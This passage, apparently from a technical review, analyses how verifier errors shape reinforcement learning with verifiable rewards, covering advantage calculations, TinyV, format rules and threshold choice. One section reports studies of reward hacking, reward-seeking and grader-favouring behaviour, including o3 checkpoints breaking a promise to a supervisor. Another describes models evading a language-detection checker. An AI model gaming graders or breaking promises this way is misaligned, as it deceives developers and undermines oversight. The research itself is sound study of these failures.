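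This is the result of Rad and colleagues in another form. If "right" means "soundly reasoned", β is the verifier's false-positive rate, 1 − α is its false-negative rate, and α − β is Youden's J. The argument also has the same weakness, because β is an average over all unsound reasoning. A faulty method that nearly always gives the right answer on the training problems receives as much reward as a valid one, so training will reinforce it. Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail when a model starts with strong biases or false beliefs. They suspect that this explains the poor readability and mixed languages of the DeepSeek model trained by reinforcement learning alone.

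Their measurements partly support the theory. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics with DAPO, an open training recipe based on GRPO, and had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model check the reasoning. On training questions that the policy had learned to answer correctly almost every time, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose during training. But after 400 steps, about 30% of the right answers to the median question still rested on faulty reasoning, and the answer check gave almost no further training signal on these questions because nearly all the answers were already right.

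Wen and colleagues also used AIME problems to compare the untrained model with a published model trained by the same recipe. AIME answers are whole numbers that a model can sometimes guess, and the untrained model caught up when given enough attempts per problem. When they counted a correct answer only if its reasoning was also sound, the trained model stayed ahead even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was smaller on easier test sets.

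The weak point is the model that checked the reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may have learned to write reasoning in which this particular checker finds no errors, so the trained model could look sounder than it is. This is a serious possibility because the judges Zhou and colleagues tested missed far more mistakes in strong models' solutions than in weak models' solutions. However, Wen and colleagues inspected some of the decisive cases by hand and agreed with the checker.

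In another experiment, which depends less on the checker, they fine-tuned fresh copies of the untrained model on solutions from different stages of training, then tested the copies on AIME. Solutions from later stages produced better models, even when the checker had marked the reasoning as flawed. Later reasoning was therefore more useful for reaching right answers, which is good evidence that reasoning improved, but not that every step was sound. Together, the theory and experiments make it likely that answer checks improve reasoning on average. Removing the remaining faulty reasoning would require a verifier that checks the steps.

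### Whether models learn to pursue the grader's approval

Rewarded mistakes might also change how a model behaves outside the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers found that models that learned to hack in the company's own training environments also became misaligned more broadly. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, reproduced some of these results with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

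The two studies seem to conflict on whether telling the model during training that hacking is allowed reduces misalignment. It did in Anthropic's experiments, but in the reproduction a prompt asking the model to hack led to the highest average rate of misalignment. One reader of the reproduction noted that misalignment was rare on every test but one and that the error bars were fairly wide, so the conflict may not mean much. The models in these studies had learned to cheat, whereas the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment came from honest attempts. Zhang suggests that this difference matters but didn't test it.

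One explanation for such wider effects is that the model has learned to reason about what would earn a high reward and to act accordingly, which Meinke (2026) calls reward-seeking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. Reward hacking doesn't require such reasoning. The game-playing boat that circled a lagoon for points hacked its reward without any concept of a grader. A model can also be reward-seeking without hacking, if it could cheat but doesn't because it expects the grader to notice. Because such a model's behaviour looks exactly as intended, reward-seeking is hard to detect by watching what a model does.

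Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) avoided this problem by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its supposed grader prefers, the model gives the grader more weight than the users. They ran similar comparisons with the company's leadership and with a fictional European law.

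They applied this to four checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly favored the grader as reinforcement learning went on, while comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if they said that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants finished tasks. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late checkpoint had already been breaking the promise at close to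 the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the large gap came from the model becoming much more honest when it believed that the grader rewards honesty.

The o3 results don't show that verifier errors cause reward-seeking. Working out what the grader favours helps a model score higher under almost any reward, including an accurate one, and the study had no comparison run with a better verifier. Two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack coding tests provide more direct evidence. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. But Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the original models, not with models given the same training with sound tests, so some of the increase may come from reinforcement learning itself.

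Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reportedly represents easily hacked environments differently from other environments, and this difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) was the first published attempt to repeat the o3 finding on an open model. It applied the method to versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore not be a general result of RLVR, and o3 is only one training run. However, a null result with this method is weak evidence, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and fine-tuning many times before the measurements became reliable. They warn that finding no effect on a new model may only mean that the set-up was poor.

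RLVR does seem to have changed Olmo 3 in a related way. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* found that during the RLVR stage the model became more likely to mention that it was being tested, after an earlier stage of training had almost eliminated such remarks. It also cites a comparison of two versions that differ only in the length of RLVR, in which the one trained for about three more weeks made these remarks roughly twice as often. These findings are compatible with vigji's result, because a model can recognise a test without trying to please whoever grades it.

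## How strict verifiers suppress exploration

In RLVR, exploration means sampling correct solutions that are still rare, either because the policy seldom solves the problem or because the solution uses an unusual method. Training can reinforce such a solution only if the verifier accepts it. A strict verifier rejects many correct solutions, which suppresses exploration in four ways. It leaves rare successes unrewarded, gives some correct solutions negative advantages, narrows the policy towards the answer formats it accepts, and leads developers to drop problems it can't check.

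### All-rejected groups

Suppose a policy solves a problem 5% of the time and samples 8 rollouts per group. With a perfect verifier, 1 − 0.95⁸ = 33.7% of groups contain an accepted solution. If the verifier rejects 40% of correct solutions at random, each rollout's chance of acceptance falls to 3%, and only 1 − 0.97⁸ = 21.6% of groups contain an accepted solution. In the remaining groups, every rollout is rejected and every advantage is zero. The strict verifier therefore removes the learning signal from more than a third of the groups that would have had one with a perfect verifier.

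For a policy that solves the problem half the time, the same false-negative rate lowers the share only from 99.6% to 94.2%. The signal disappears mainly on hard prompts, where model judges without a reference answer also wrongly rejected the most solutions in Zhou and colleagues' data.

If the verifier's errors are random, a developer can recover the lost signal by sampling more rollouts. When the verifier accepts 3% of rollouts, 13 or 14 rollouts give about the same chance of an accepted solution as 8 rollouts with a perfect verifier. But if the verifier can't parse the reference answer to a prompt, it may reject every correct solution to that prompt, and extra rollouts won't help.

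*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a path-finding task that the starting model never solved: a variant of GRPO, two methods that assign credit to individual steps, and one that trains for the best of several attempts. None of them ever earned a reward or solved the task, although the step-level methods ran for about five times as long as the others. All four succeeded on a version that the starting model could already solve about 20% of the time. The rewards were zero because the starting model was weak, not because the verifier was strict, but a policy also receives only zero rewards when a verifier rejects all its correct solutions.

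### Negative advantages for right solutions

When the verifier accepts some of a group's correct solutions and rejects others, the rejected ones get a negative advantage. Suppose 3 of 8 rollouts are correct. A perfect verifier gives each of them an advantage of +1.29. If the verifier rejects one of the three, that rollout's advantage drops to −0.58, and the advantage of the other two rises to +1.73. The update then makes the rejected solution less likely, just as it does the five wrong ones.

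The penalty for a rejected rollout depends on how many others in its group the verifier accepts. In a group of 8, the rejected rollout's advantage is −0.38 if the verifier accepts one other, −1.00 if it accepts four, and −2.65 if it accepts all seven. So false negatives mainly remove learning signal while a prompt is hard, but once the policy has become good at it, they mainly penalise correct solutions.

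When a verifier rejects correct solutions at random, the penalties cancel out over many groups, so the policy still improved in programming experiments by Rad and colleagues, even though the verifier randomly rejected 70% of correct programs. But if the verifier always rejects a particular method or notation, the penalties don't cancel out, and training discourages correct solutions that use it.

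### TinyV: measuring the loss and recovering some of it

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured false negatives in a large dataset, followed them through training, and then tried to correct them. The figures here come from that preprint.

Xu and colleagues began with Big-Math, a collection of just over 250,000 mathematics problems, and had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each problem four times. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule checker, rejected about 226,000 responses that had a properly boxed answer. Two language models then assessed each rejected response, and the researchers counted it as right only if both models judged it right. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses (38.5%) were right. A manual check of 200 of these found one mistake.

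The abstract overstates the problem by presenting the 38% as a share of all the model's responses. The model wrote about a million responses, so the checker could have accepted at most about 775,000. That implies a false-negative rate of at least 10% across the dataset, but the rate could be well below 38%. The most common cause of false negatives was ordinary language in the reference answer or the response. For example, one reference was "any odd number of participants" and the model wrote "odd". The next most common causes were differences in formatting and mathematical notation.

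To see how such errors affect training, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 5,000 hard questions, with 8 rollouts per question. The rule-based Prime Verifier supplied the rewards, and the two language models relabelled the rollouts afterwards. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected every answer in 50% of groups, but only 35% of groups contained no correct answer. About three in ten of the fully rejected groups therefore contained a correct answer that the policy could have learned from.

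This gap narrowed later in training, but the false negatives persisted. On average, about 20% of all rollouts were correct but rejected, so the checker must have rejected a larger share of the correct rollouts. The relabelling also revealed more groups in which every answer was correct, where a single false rejection carries the largest penalty. These results fit the advantage calculation, which predicts a shift from lost signal to penalties on correct answers.

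Xu and colleagues also prove that false negatives reduce "learnability", their term for how much the policy changes at each training step. This result is weaker support than it sounds, since a larger change isn't necessarily a larger improvement, and the proof assumes that training with accurate rewards raises the success rate at every step.

Their remedy, also called TinyV, is a small verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 159,000 labelled answers, half of them correct. Some of the correct answers were artificial examples written in unusual forms. TinyV runs only when the rule checker rejects a response, and it can overturn the rejection. Using it added about 6% overhead to training. The table compares models trained with the rule checker alone to models trained with both.

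| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B, rule checker | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule checker | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Most of the gain is on HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues assembled from 250 questions with hard-to-check answers. Half of these questions come from Big-Math, which also supplied the training questions, although the researchers avoided overlap between the test and training questions. The other test sets show a mix of small gains and small losses. The AMC test is so short that the 1.2-point loss is one question and the 4.8-point gain is four.

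The training questions also favoured TinyV, because Xu and colleagues chose 5,000 on which the rule checker had already made false negatives. The benefit would probably be smaller on a more typical dataset. The experiment still shows that when false negatives are common, correcting them can improve the trained model, and that the improvement is largest on the kinds of answers the rule checker rejected.

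TinyV can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it may add false positives but can't remove any. *MaxProof*, MiniMax's account of training a model to write proofs, describes the opposite choice of tolerating more false negatives to keep false positives down.

### When the policy can change its format

A policy can sometimes avoid a false negative by writing the same solution differently. Egashira and colleagues tested this on their arithmetic task by adding rules to a perfect verifier so that it rejected certain correct answers. One rule rejected any response containing the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed formula, which was the most common formatting pattern when they trained with the perfect verifier. The models first stopped using the marker and then learned the arithmetic, reaching nearly the same accuracy as with the perfect verifier.

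They then tried a much harsher rule that rejected every response in English. Since the models almost always answered in English, the false-negative rate began close to 100%. It fell quickly once the models found responses that the verifier would accept, and accuracy then rose. This rule delayed training more than the formatting rule did, but the models did not lose their ability to do arithmetic.

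Qwen escaped by learning to answer in Chinese, and OLMo by inserting repetitive English words that caused the language-detection software to misclassify its responses. A developer would want neither behaviour from a model given a question in English. The final accuracy doesn't reflect these problems, because the perfect verifier used to measure it checks only the numerical answer.

Recovery was possible because the policy occasionally wrote a correct answer that the verifier accepted. In a group of four, a lone accepted rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, so the policy can quickly learn a rare way around the rule. Arithmetic also makes the rule easier to get around, since changing the language doesn't change the sum. Egashira and colleagues argue that if a verifier rejects every answer in a whole domain, training on that domain can at best plateau. This isn't an experimental result, but it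 follows directly from the lack of any reward. Whether false negatives only delay learning therefore depends less on their rate than on whether the verifier still accepts some correct solutions.

Rigid format requirements can also suppress exploration in ordinary training. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models from several families on about 8,000 school and competition problems each. They found that enforcing a strict format, such as a final answer in a box, penalised exploration, lowered the models' final performance, and often made their reasoning needlessly long. Models that initially followed instructions poorly were affected most. Zeng and colleagues therefore dropped the format reward and rewarded only correct answers.

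*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), by contrast, reports that base models quickly learned to put their answers between two tags without a separate reward for formatting. Its checker looked for an answer between the tags and gave a reward only if that answer exactly matched the reference.

The likely explanation is how often the starting model already used the required format. With the *Open-Reasoner-Zero* prompt, even an untrained base model usually produced well-formatted responses. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time. If it formats 90% of its right answers correctly, 53% of groups of 8 responses contain an accepted answer, close to the 57% it would get from a perfect verifier. If it formats only 20% of them correctly, the share falls to 15%. At the 90% rate, the model can learn the format and the mathematics together, but at the 20% rate it receives few rewards for either.

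A better prompt, or a checker that recognises more formats, can thus provide much of the benefit of a more accurate verifier. Fine-tuning can also teach the format beforehand, but Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on conventional instruction data before reinforcement learning restricted their exploration and made the final models worse.

### Problems that never reach training

Developers often avoid false negatives by leaving out problems whose answers are hard to check. Xu and colleagues point out that this usually excludes problems with answers in words or complicated expressions. The verifier's error rate then looks low because the dataset contains only problems that the verifier handles well. The policy also isn't trained on the excluded problems.

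Prompts can also be excluded automatically. The training recipe DAPO discards prompts on which the verifier accepts every rollout or none. If the verifier rejects all the correct answers to a prompt, this filter treats the prompt like one that is too hard. False negatives also make problems look harder than they are, which makes it harder to choose problems of the right difficulty. Zeng and colleagues found that training failed unless the problems matched what the base model could explore.

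To test the effect of training only on easily checked problems, Xu and colleagues used the same rule checker with 5,000 questions from DeepScaleR, a dataset in which most answers are plain numbers or simple expressions. These models scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, compared with 58.6% and 62.7% for models trained on the harder-to-check Big-Math questions. Training on hard-to-check questions seemed to prepare models better for similar questions, even though the checker rejected many correct answers.

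However, the two datasets differ in difficulty and origin as well as in how easily a program can check their answers, and HardVerify-Math draws partly on Big-Math. The advantage also did not extend to AMC, where the Qwen2.5-Math model trained on DeepScaleR scored 56.6%, higher than the versions trained on Big-Math with or without TinyV. A cleaner test would use equally difficult problems from one source and vary only the form of the answers.

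### Partial credit for tests

In programming, an all-or-nothing reward requires a program to pass every test. Rewarding the share of tests passed instead can produce a signal even when no program in the group is right.

Suppose each problem has three tests, seven of the eight programs pass one test, and the eighth passes two. With all-or-nothing rewards, this is an all-rejected group. With partial credit, the eighth program gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct program would get in a group of failures. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the difference between a small improvement and a complete solution.

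Partial credit helps if learning to pass two tests makes it easier to learn to pass all three. It can do harm if the program passed the two tests by a shortcut that can't be extended to the third. It also raises the reward for near misses when the group already contains a right program. Suppose a group has one right program, three that pass two of the three tests, and four that pass none. With all-or-nothing rewards, the right program gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. With partial credit, the right program gets +1.61 and each near miss gets +0.75, so training reinforces three wrong programs along with the right one.

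There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger. Plesner and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed, and their models learned well on short programming problems, but those runs compared kinds of noise, not kinds of reward. The zero-reward experiments show that finer-grained credit isn't enough by itself. The step-level methods in those experiments estimated the value of a partial solution by having the policy finish it several times and checking the results. When every attempt failed the final check, every estimate was zero. Tests can avoid this problem because they give credit directly to partly correct programs, but only if the policy's programs pass at least some tests and don't all pass the same number.

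### Exploration also shrinks under a perfect verifier

A policy that loses unusual solutions during training hasn't necessarily had a strict verifier. The theory of Rad and colleagues predicts the same loss when the verifier makes no mistakes. Let yᵢ be the share of a policy's right solutions to a prompt that use method i. In their model, these shares change at the rate

dyᵢ/dt = κ · yᵢ · (yᵢ − Σⱼ yⱼ²), with κ = η · (J/σ) · p(1 − p)

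where, as before, p is the chance of a wrong response, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, η is the learning rate and J is Youden's J. A method gains ground only if its share is above the sum of the squared shares. If three methods have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, that sum is 0.38, so the first method grows and the other two shrink. Eventually only the first is left.

All three methods earn the same reward, but training reinforces the most common one most often because the policy samples it most often. The equation assumes that each method has its own parameter. In a real language model, reinforcing one method also affects others that share its steps, which could slow or speed up the loss of the less common methods.

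In the equation, random false negatives lower J/σ, which slows the loss of methods. The same factor appears in the equation for the rise in accuracy, so it cancels when one equation is divided by the other. Two policies that reach the same accuracy should therefore have lost the same amount of diversity, even if one was trained with a perfect verifier and the other with a verifier that makes random errors. This holds for the average update. With small groups, chance also removes some rare methods, and a policy that needs more steps to reach a given accuracy has more opportunities to lose them this way.

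If false negatives are instead systematic, so that the verifier always rejects one right method, that method behaves like a wrong one in the equations, and its share falls towards zero even if it was the most common at the start. The policy then settles on the most common method that the verifier accepts, whereas under a perfect verifier it would settle on the method it already favoured. In the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, Qwen switched from English to Chinese in this way, although it had answered almost entirely in English at the start.

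Researchers disagree about whether real models lose diversity under RLVR, and most of the dispute concerns pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts. According to Wen and colleagues, the developers of GRPO noticed in 2024 that training raised pass@1 but not pass@k, and Yue and colleagues studied this systematically in 2025. Some trained models solve fewer problems than their base models when both get many attempts. One interpretation is that the base model already contains all the reasoning paths, and training makes it sample the good ones more reliably while losing some of the rest.

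Zeng and colleagues found the opposite with Mistral-Small-24B. After training, its pass@k on two competition test sets was 13 to 30 points higher than the base model's, for k up to 128. Its success rate with one attempt eventually exceeded the base model's with eight attempts. The gap between its own success rates with one attempt and with eight also widened during training, which is hard to explain if the policy had settled on one solution per problem. This was only one model, and it started from a fairly low level, so it may have had more to gain than the Qwen models that many other studies used.

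Some of the reported decline may not be a loss of ability, because a base model given enough attempts also gets credit for lucky guesses, as in Wen and colleagues' AIME comparison.

Part of the loss, where it occurs, seems to come from reinforcing correct responses. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* trained three models only by penalising wrong responses. This improved pass@k over the base model for every k up to 256 and often did at least as well as PPO or GRPO. The result fits the theory, in which reinforcement concentrates probability on the most common right method, while penalties fall most heavily on the most common wrong one and leave more probability for everything else.

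Training only with penalties could be especially sensitive to a strict verifier, because a false negative makes a correct solution less likely and no later acceptance directly makes it more likely again.

### Separating the two causes

To measure how much of a loss in diversity comes from the verifier, researchers would need to train copies of the same policy on the same problems, some with a strict verifier and some with an accurate one. They should then compare the copies at equal accuracy as well as after equal numbers of steps. A policy trained with a strict verifier learns more slowly, so after the same number of steps it may look more diverse only because it has changed less.

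The correct solutions that disappeared can indicate whether the training algorithm or the verifier is responsible. If the algorithm is responsible, the policy should lose methods that were rare at the start, whether or not the strict verifier accepts them. If the verifier is responsible, the policy should lose methods that the strict verifier rejects, including common ones, and the copies of the policy trained with the accurate verifier should keep more of those methods.

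The final scoring has to use a judge that accepts right answers in any format. If researchers measure pass@k with the strict checker, the base model loses credit for right answers in formats that the trained model has learned to avoid, so training appears to add more ability than it does. This distortion shrinks as k grows, because the base model is more likely to use an accepted format at least once. A gain that persists at k = 128, like the one Zeng and colleagues measured, is therefore harder to explain by formatting alone.

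The TinyV experiment has most of this design, since it changes the verifier while keeping the model and the training questions fixed. But Xu and colleagues scored one answer per question, so their results show that fewer false negatives can raise accuracy, not whether the policy kept a wider range of solutions. Sampling a few hundred answers per question from the same trained models, and sorting the correct ones by method and format, would begin to measure that range.

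## Whether to err on the strict or the lenient side

A developer who can't eliminate a verifier's errors can often choose which kind is more common. Many verifiers give each response a score, such as a judge's rating out of 10, and accept it if the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

### The trade-off along an ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a verifier's recall against its false-positive rate at every threshold. It runs from (0, 0), where the verifier rejects everything, to (1, 1), where it accepts everything. An uninformative verifier's curve is the diagonal between these points. Rad and colleagues note that Youden's J is the height of a verifier's curve above that diagonal.

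The table gives three points on the curve of an invented judge, for prompts that the policy solves 5% of the time.

| Accept if the score is at least | Recall | False-positive rate | J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 14% |
| 8 | 70% | 5% | 0.65 | 42% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% | 0.395 | 81% |

J is highest at a threshold of 8, but precision nearly doubles when the threshold rises from 8 to 10. J gives equal weight to a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of the false-positive rate. When only 5% of responses are right, however, a point of the false-positive rate covers 19 times as many responses as a point of recall.

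The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves that the best possible ROC curve is concave, so each further step towards leniency gains less recall for the same increase in false positives. Real judges' curves are not always concave, and a stricter threshold can then lower precision.

### Two verifiers with the same J

Suppose again that the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, and that two verifiers, each with a J of 0.5, make errors at random. The strict one rejects every wrong solution and half of the right ones. The lenient one accepts every right solution and half of the wrong ones.

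The strict verifier accepts 2.5% of responses and the lenient one 52.5%. The advantage gap between right and wrong solutions is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, as derived for random errors above:

strict: 0.5 / √(0.025 × 0.975) = 3.2

lenient: 0.5 / √(0.525 × 0.475) = 1.0

| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted solutions that are right | 100% | 9.5% |
| Groups of 8 with a learning signal | 18% | 99% |
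| Advantage gap in very large groups | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Average gap in groups of 32 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Average gap in groups of 8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Average gap in groups of 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The formula assumes very large groups. In small groups, the strict verifier often rejects every rollout, which makes all the advantages zero. Averaged over all possible groups of 8, its lead shrinks from a factor of more than 3 to about 1.4, and in groups of 4 it almost disappears.

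The lenient verifier's 99% is less useful than it looks. In 66% of groups of 8, every rollout is wrong, and the verifier nearly always accepts some and rejects others, so the update favours some wrong solutions over others for no good reason.

On easy prompts the comparison reverses. If the policy is right 95% of the time, the gap in very large groups is 3.2 for the lenient verifier and 1.0 for the strict one. The two are equal when the policy is right half the time. GRPO gives the largest advantages to whichever verdict is rare, so the rare verdict should be reliable. Acceptances are rare on hard prompts and reliable if the verifier is strict, while rejections are rare on easy prompts and reliable if it is lenient.

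Some real verifiers resemble the lenient one. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that when a language model checked its own answers, nearly all the answers it rejected were wrong, but a substantial share of those it accepted were wrong too.

### Experiments that disagree

In the programming experiments by Rad and colleagues, false positives reduced accuracy more than false negatives did. With J at 0.3 in both cases, the model reached 16.0% accuracy when the verifier rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones, and 14.6% when it accepted 70% of wrong programs and rejected no correct ones. If the untrained model solved about the same share of training problems as validation problems (12.8%), the calculation above gives average gaps of 0.75 and 0.60, respectively, for their groups of 8, which is consistent with the higher accuracy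 under the stricter verifier.

The different explanation that Rad and colleagues offer doesn't fit the result. They say the result supports their theory of how fast the last wrong responses disappear. But that theory predicts faster progress without false negatives, so the verifier with only false positives should have done better, and it did worse. The theory also describes a policy that is nearly always right, while the policy they trained was still wrong more than 80% of the time.

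Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, reporting that false negatives reduced accuracy faster than false positives. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, flipping correct verdicts to create false positives and false negatives, each at rates from 0 to 50%. They also varied the number of rollouts per prompt between 8, 16 and 32, training each model once in each of 108 settings. They also report that extra rollouts did not close the gap with a perfect verifier.

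The evidence that the two errors differ in their effect is weak. Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted a formula to the runs. For the larger model, it predicts accuracy 2.3 percentage points lower with 50% false negatives than with 50% false positives. For the smaller model, it predicts accuracy 4.4 points lower with false positives. The larger model's formula also predicts that a verifier with 30% of either error alone will train a model about 8 points more accurate than a perfect verifier would. That is hard to believe, and it contradicts their statement that false negatives steadily reduce accuracy.

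The reversal between the two models may still be a real effect, since it roughly matches the calculation, but with one run per setting it could also be chance. With a perfect verifier, the formulas give a final accuracy of 61% to 68% for the larger model and 40% to 53% for the smaller one. False negatives should do more harm than false positives when accuracy is above 50%, and less when it is below.

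The finding about compute needs a similar qualification. The formula adds the same 3.4 points to the larger model's accuracy for each doubling of rollouts, whatever the error rates, so it can't show whether more rollouts narrow the gap caused by verifier errors. In additional runs with equal rates of both errors, the larger model did better with 30% errors and 64 rollouts than with a perfect verifier and 4, so the extra rollouts more than made up for the errors. The study doesn't test whether much longer training would do the same, because it used a KL penalty and one pass through the data.

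Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the two error rates with Qwen3 8B on MBPP, again with one run for nearly every setting. The September 2026 version of their paper explains why this sweep can't show which error is worse. For each group, they made two independent random decisions: whether to turn every failed test into a pass, and whether to turn every pass into a failure. If a is the false-negative rate and b the false-positive rate, the group's advantages are

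- unchanged with probability (1 − a)(1 − b),
- reversed with probability ab, when both changes happen,
- zero with probability a + b − 2ab, when only one happens and all the rewards become equal.

Swapping a and b leaves all three probabilities the same. A verifier with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives therefore gives the same distribution of learning signals as one with the rates reversed. The best rewards in those two runs were 0.896 and 0.878, so the difference must come from chance. Differences across the swapped pairs reach 2.6 points, so a small difference between single runs is weak evidence.

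Their results with model judges don't settle the question either. Both judges had recall above 90%, but the one used to train the worse policy had lower precision, so high recall wasn't enough. But a judge's precision also falls when the policy gets worse, so the low precision may be partly a result of the bad training.

Tests with naturally occurring faults seem to do harm whether they are too strict or too lenient. Rad and colleagues cite an experiment on reinforcement learning for code that added problems with such tests to the training data. Accuracy levelled off early when the tests rejected the reference solution or nobody could confirm them, and it dropped suddenly partway through training when the tests were too weak to catch wrong programs. The drop looks worse than the plateau, but the added problems differed in more than their tests, so the experiment doesn't fairly compare the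 two errors.

### What selection among many samples adds

The harm from false positives is easier to calculate when a developer uses a verifier to select answers from a finished model. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses rejection sampling, in which a model keeps answering a question until the verifier accepts. The accuracy of the accepted answer equals the verifier's precision, and the average number of attempts is one divided by the share of answers the verifier accepts. For the invented judge above, raising the threshold from 5 to 10 raises accuracy from 14% to 81% and the average number of attempts from 3 to 40.

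With an unlimited number of attempts, accuracy depends only on the strict end of the ROC curve. If the curve starts at the origin with slope m, and the model is right with probability s, accuracy approaches

m·s / (m·s + 1 − s)

At a success rate of 5%, a slope of 2 limits accuracy to 9.5%, and a slope of 100 limits it to 84%. Accuracy reaches 100% if the verifier can accept some right answers without accepting any wrong ones. The strict verifier with a J of 0.5 does this, and takes 40 attempts on average to accept an answer. The lenient one stays at 9.5% however many answers the model writes, because its scores don't separate the right answers it accepts from the wrong ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that choosing the highest-scoring of N answers has the same limit.

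Performance with a few attempts depends on the opposite, lenient end of the curve, so it doesn't predict performance with many. On GSM8K, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy when the model wrote few answers, but their accuracy differed noticeably as it wrote more. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that if a system draws N answers and submits a random accepted one, false positives lower its success rate by at most N times the average false-positive rate. A false-positive rate of 0.1% therefore lowers the success rate by at most 1 percentage point with 10 answers, but with 1,000 answers the bound reaches 100 points and is uninformative.

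Dorner and colleagues also show that, as the KL penalty in training shrinks towards zero, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty approaches the distribution produced by rejection sampling from the starting model. With the lenient verifier, this ideal policy would be right only 9.5% of the time, whereas the theory of random errors predicts a policy that is nearly always right. The two results differ because Dorner and colleagues assume that the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same response, so a wrong answer that it accepts always earns as much as a right one. With random errors, the same wrong answer earns a reward only half the time, so the policy eventually learns to give right answers instead.

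Real checkers are closer to the fixed verdicts that Dorner and colleagues assume, but real training can end far from the ideal policy. The same caveat applies to the similar result from Li and colleagues. In Zhang's experiment with leaky tests, for example, fixed errors did almost no harm. Dorner and colleagues say only that their limit "might" apply to reinforcement learning.

The threshold can be stricter for selecting answers than for training, because a system that selects answers can keep sampling until the verifier accepts one, while GRPO draws a fixed number of rollouts. The curve can also shift as the policy improves.

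### Which conditions favour which side

None of these experiments varied only the threshold of a real scoring verifier, so advice on where to set it relies more on calculation than on direct evidence.

The choice of threshold should probably depend first on whether the policy can exploit the verifier's errors. If a lower threshold accepts wrong answers that the policy can learn to produce on many prompts, the false-positive rate will rise during training, and a calculation based on the starting rate will greatly underestimate the harm. A higher threshold is safer in that case, unless it rejects every correct answer of a certain kind, because extra rollouts can't make up for that loss.

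If the verifier's errors are close to random, the choice depends mostly on how difficult the prompts are for the policy. A strict verifier gives a larger average signal on prompts that the policy solves less than half the time, and a lenient one does on prompts it solves more often. A developer could therefore start with a strict threshold and lower it as the policy improves, if the policy hasn't learned to exploit the verifier by then.

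Small groups and short runs weaken the case for strictness. In the example with a 5% success rate, the strict verifier gives no signal in nearly half of the groups of 8 that contain a right solution. If training visits each hard prompt only once or twice, the strict verifier may reject the few right solutions the policy finds, so some leniency can be worth the extra noise.

Larger computing budgets favour strictness because they allow more rollouts per problem. *IsoCompute Playbook* found that the best number of rollouts per problem grows with the budget before levelling off, and that on hard problems the extra rollouts help because more of the problems get solved. With 32 rollouts per group instead of 8, the strict verifier accepts at least one solution in 56% of groups rather than 18%, and every solution it accepts is still right.

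## How to test a verifier before and during training

Everitt and colleagues showed that a learner can't recognise corrupt rewards from the rewards alone. Moya and colleagues prove a similar limit for RLVR. Even a developer with the full record of a training run, including prompts, responses, verdicts and model parameters, is not guaranteed to detect wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

### What the training record cannot show

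The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, every response the verifier accepts is correct, while in the second, some are wrong. The prompts, verifier, starting model, training algorithm and random choices are the same in both.

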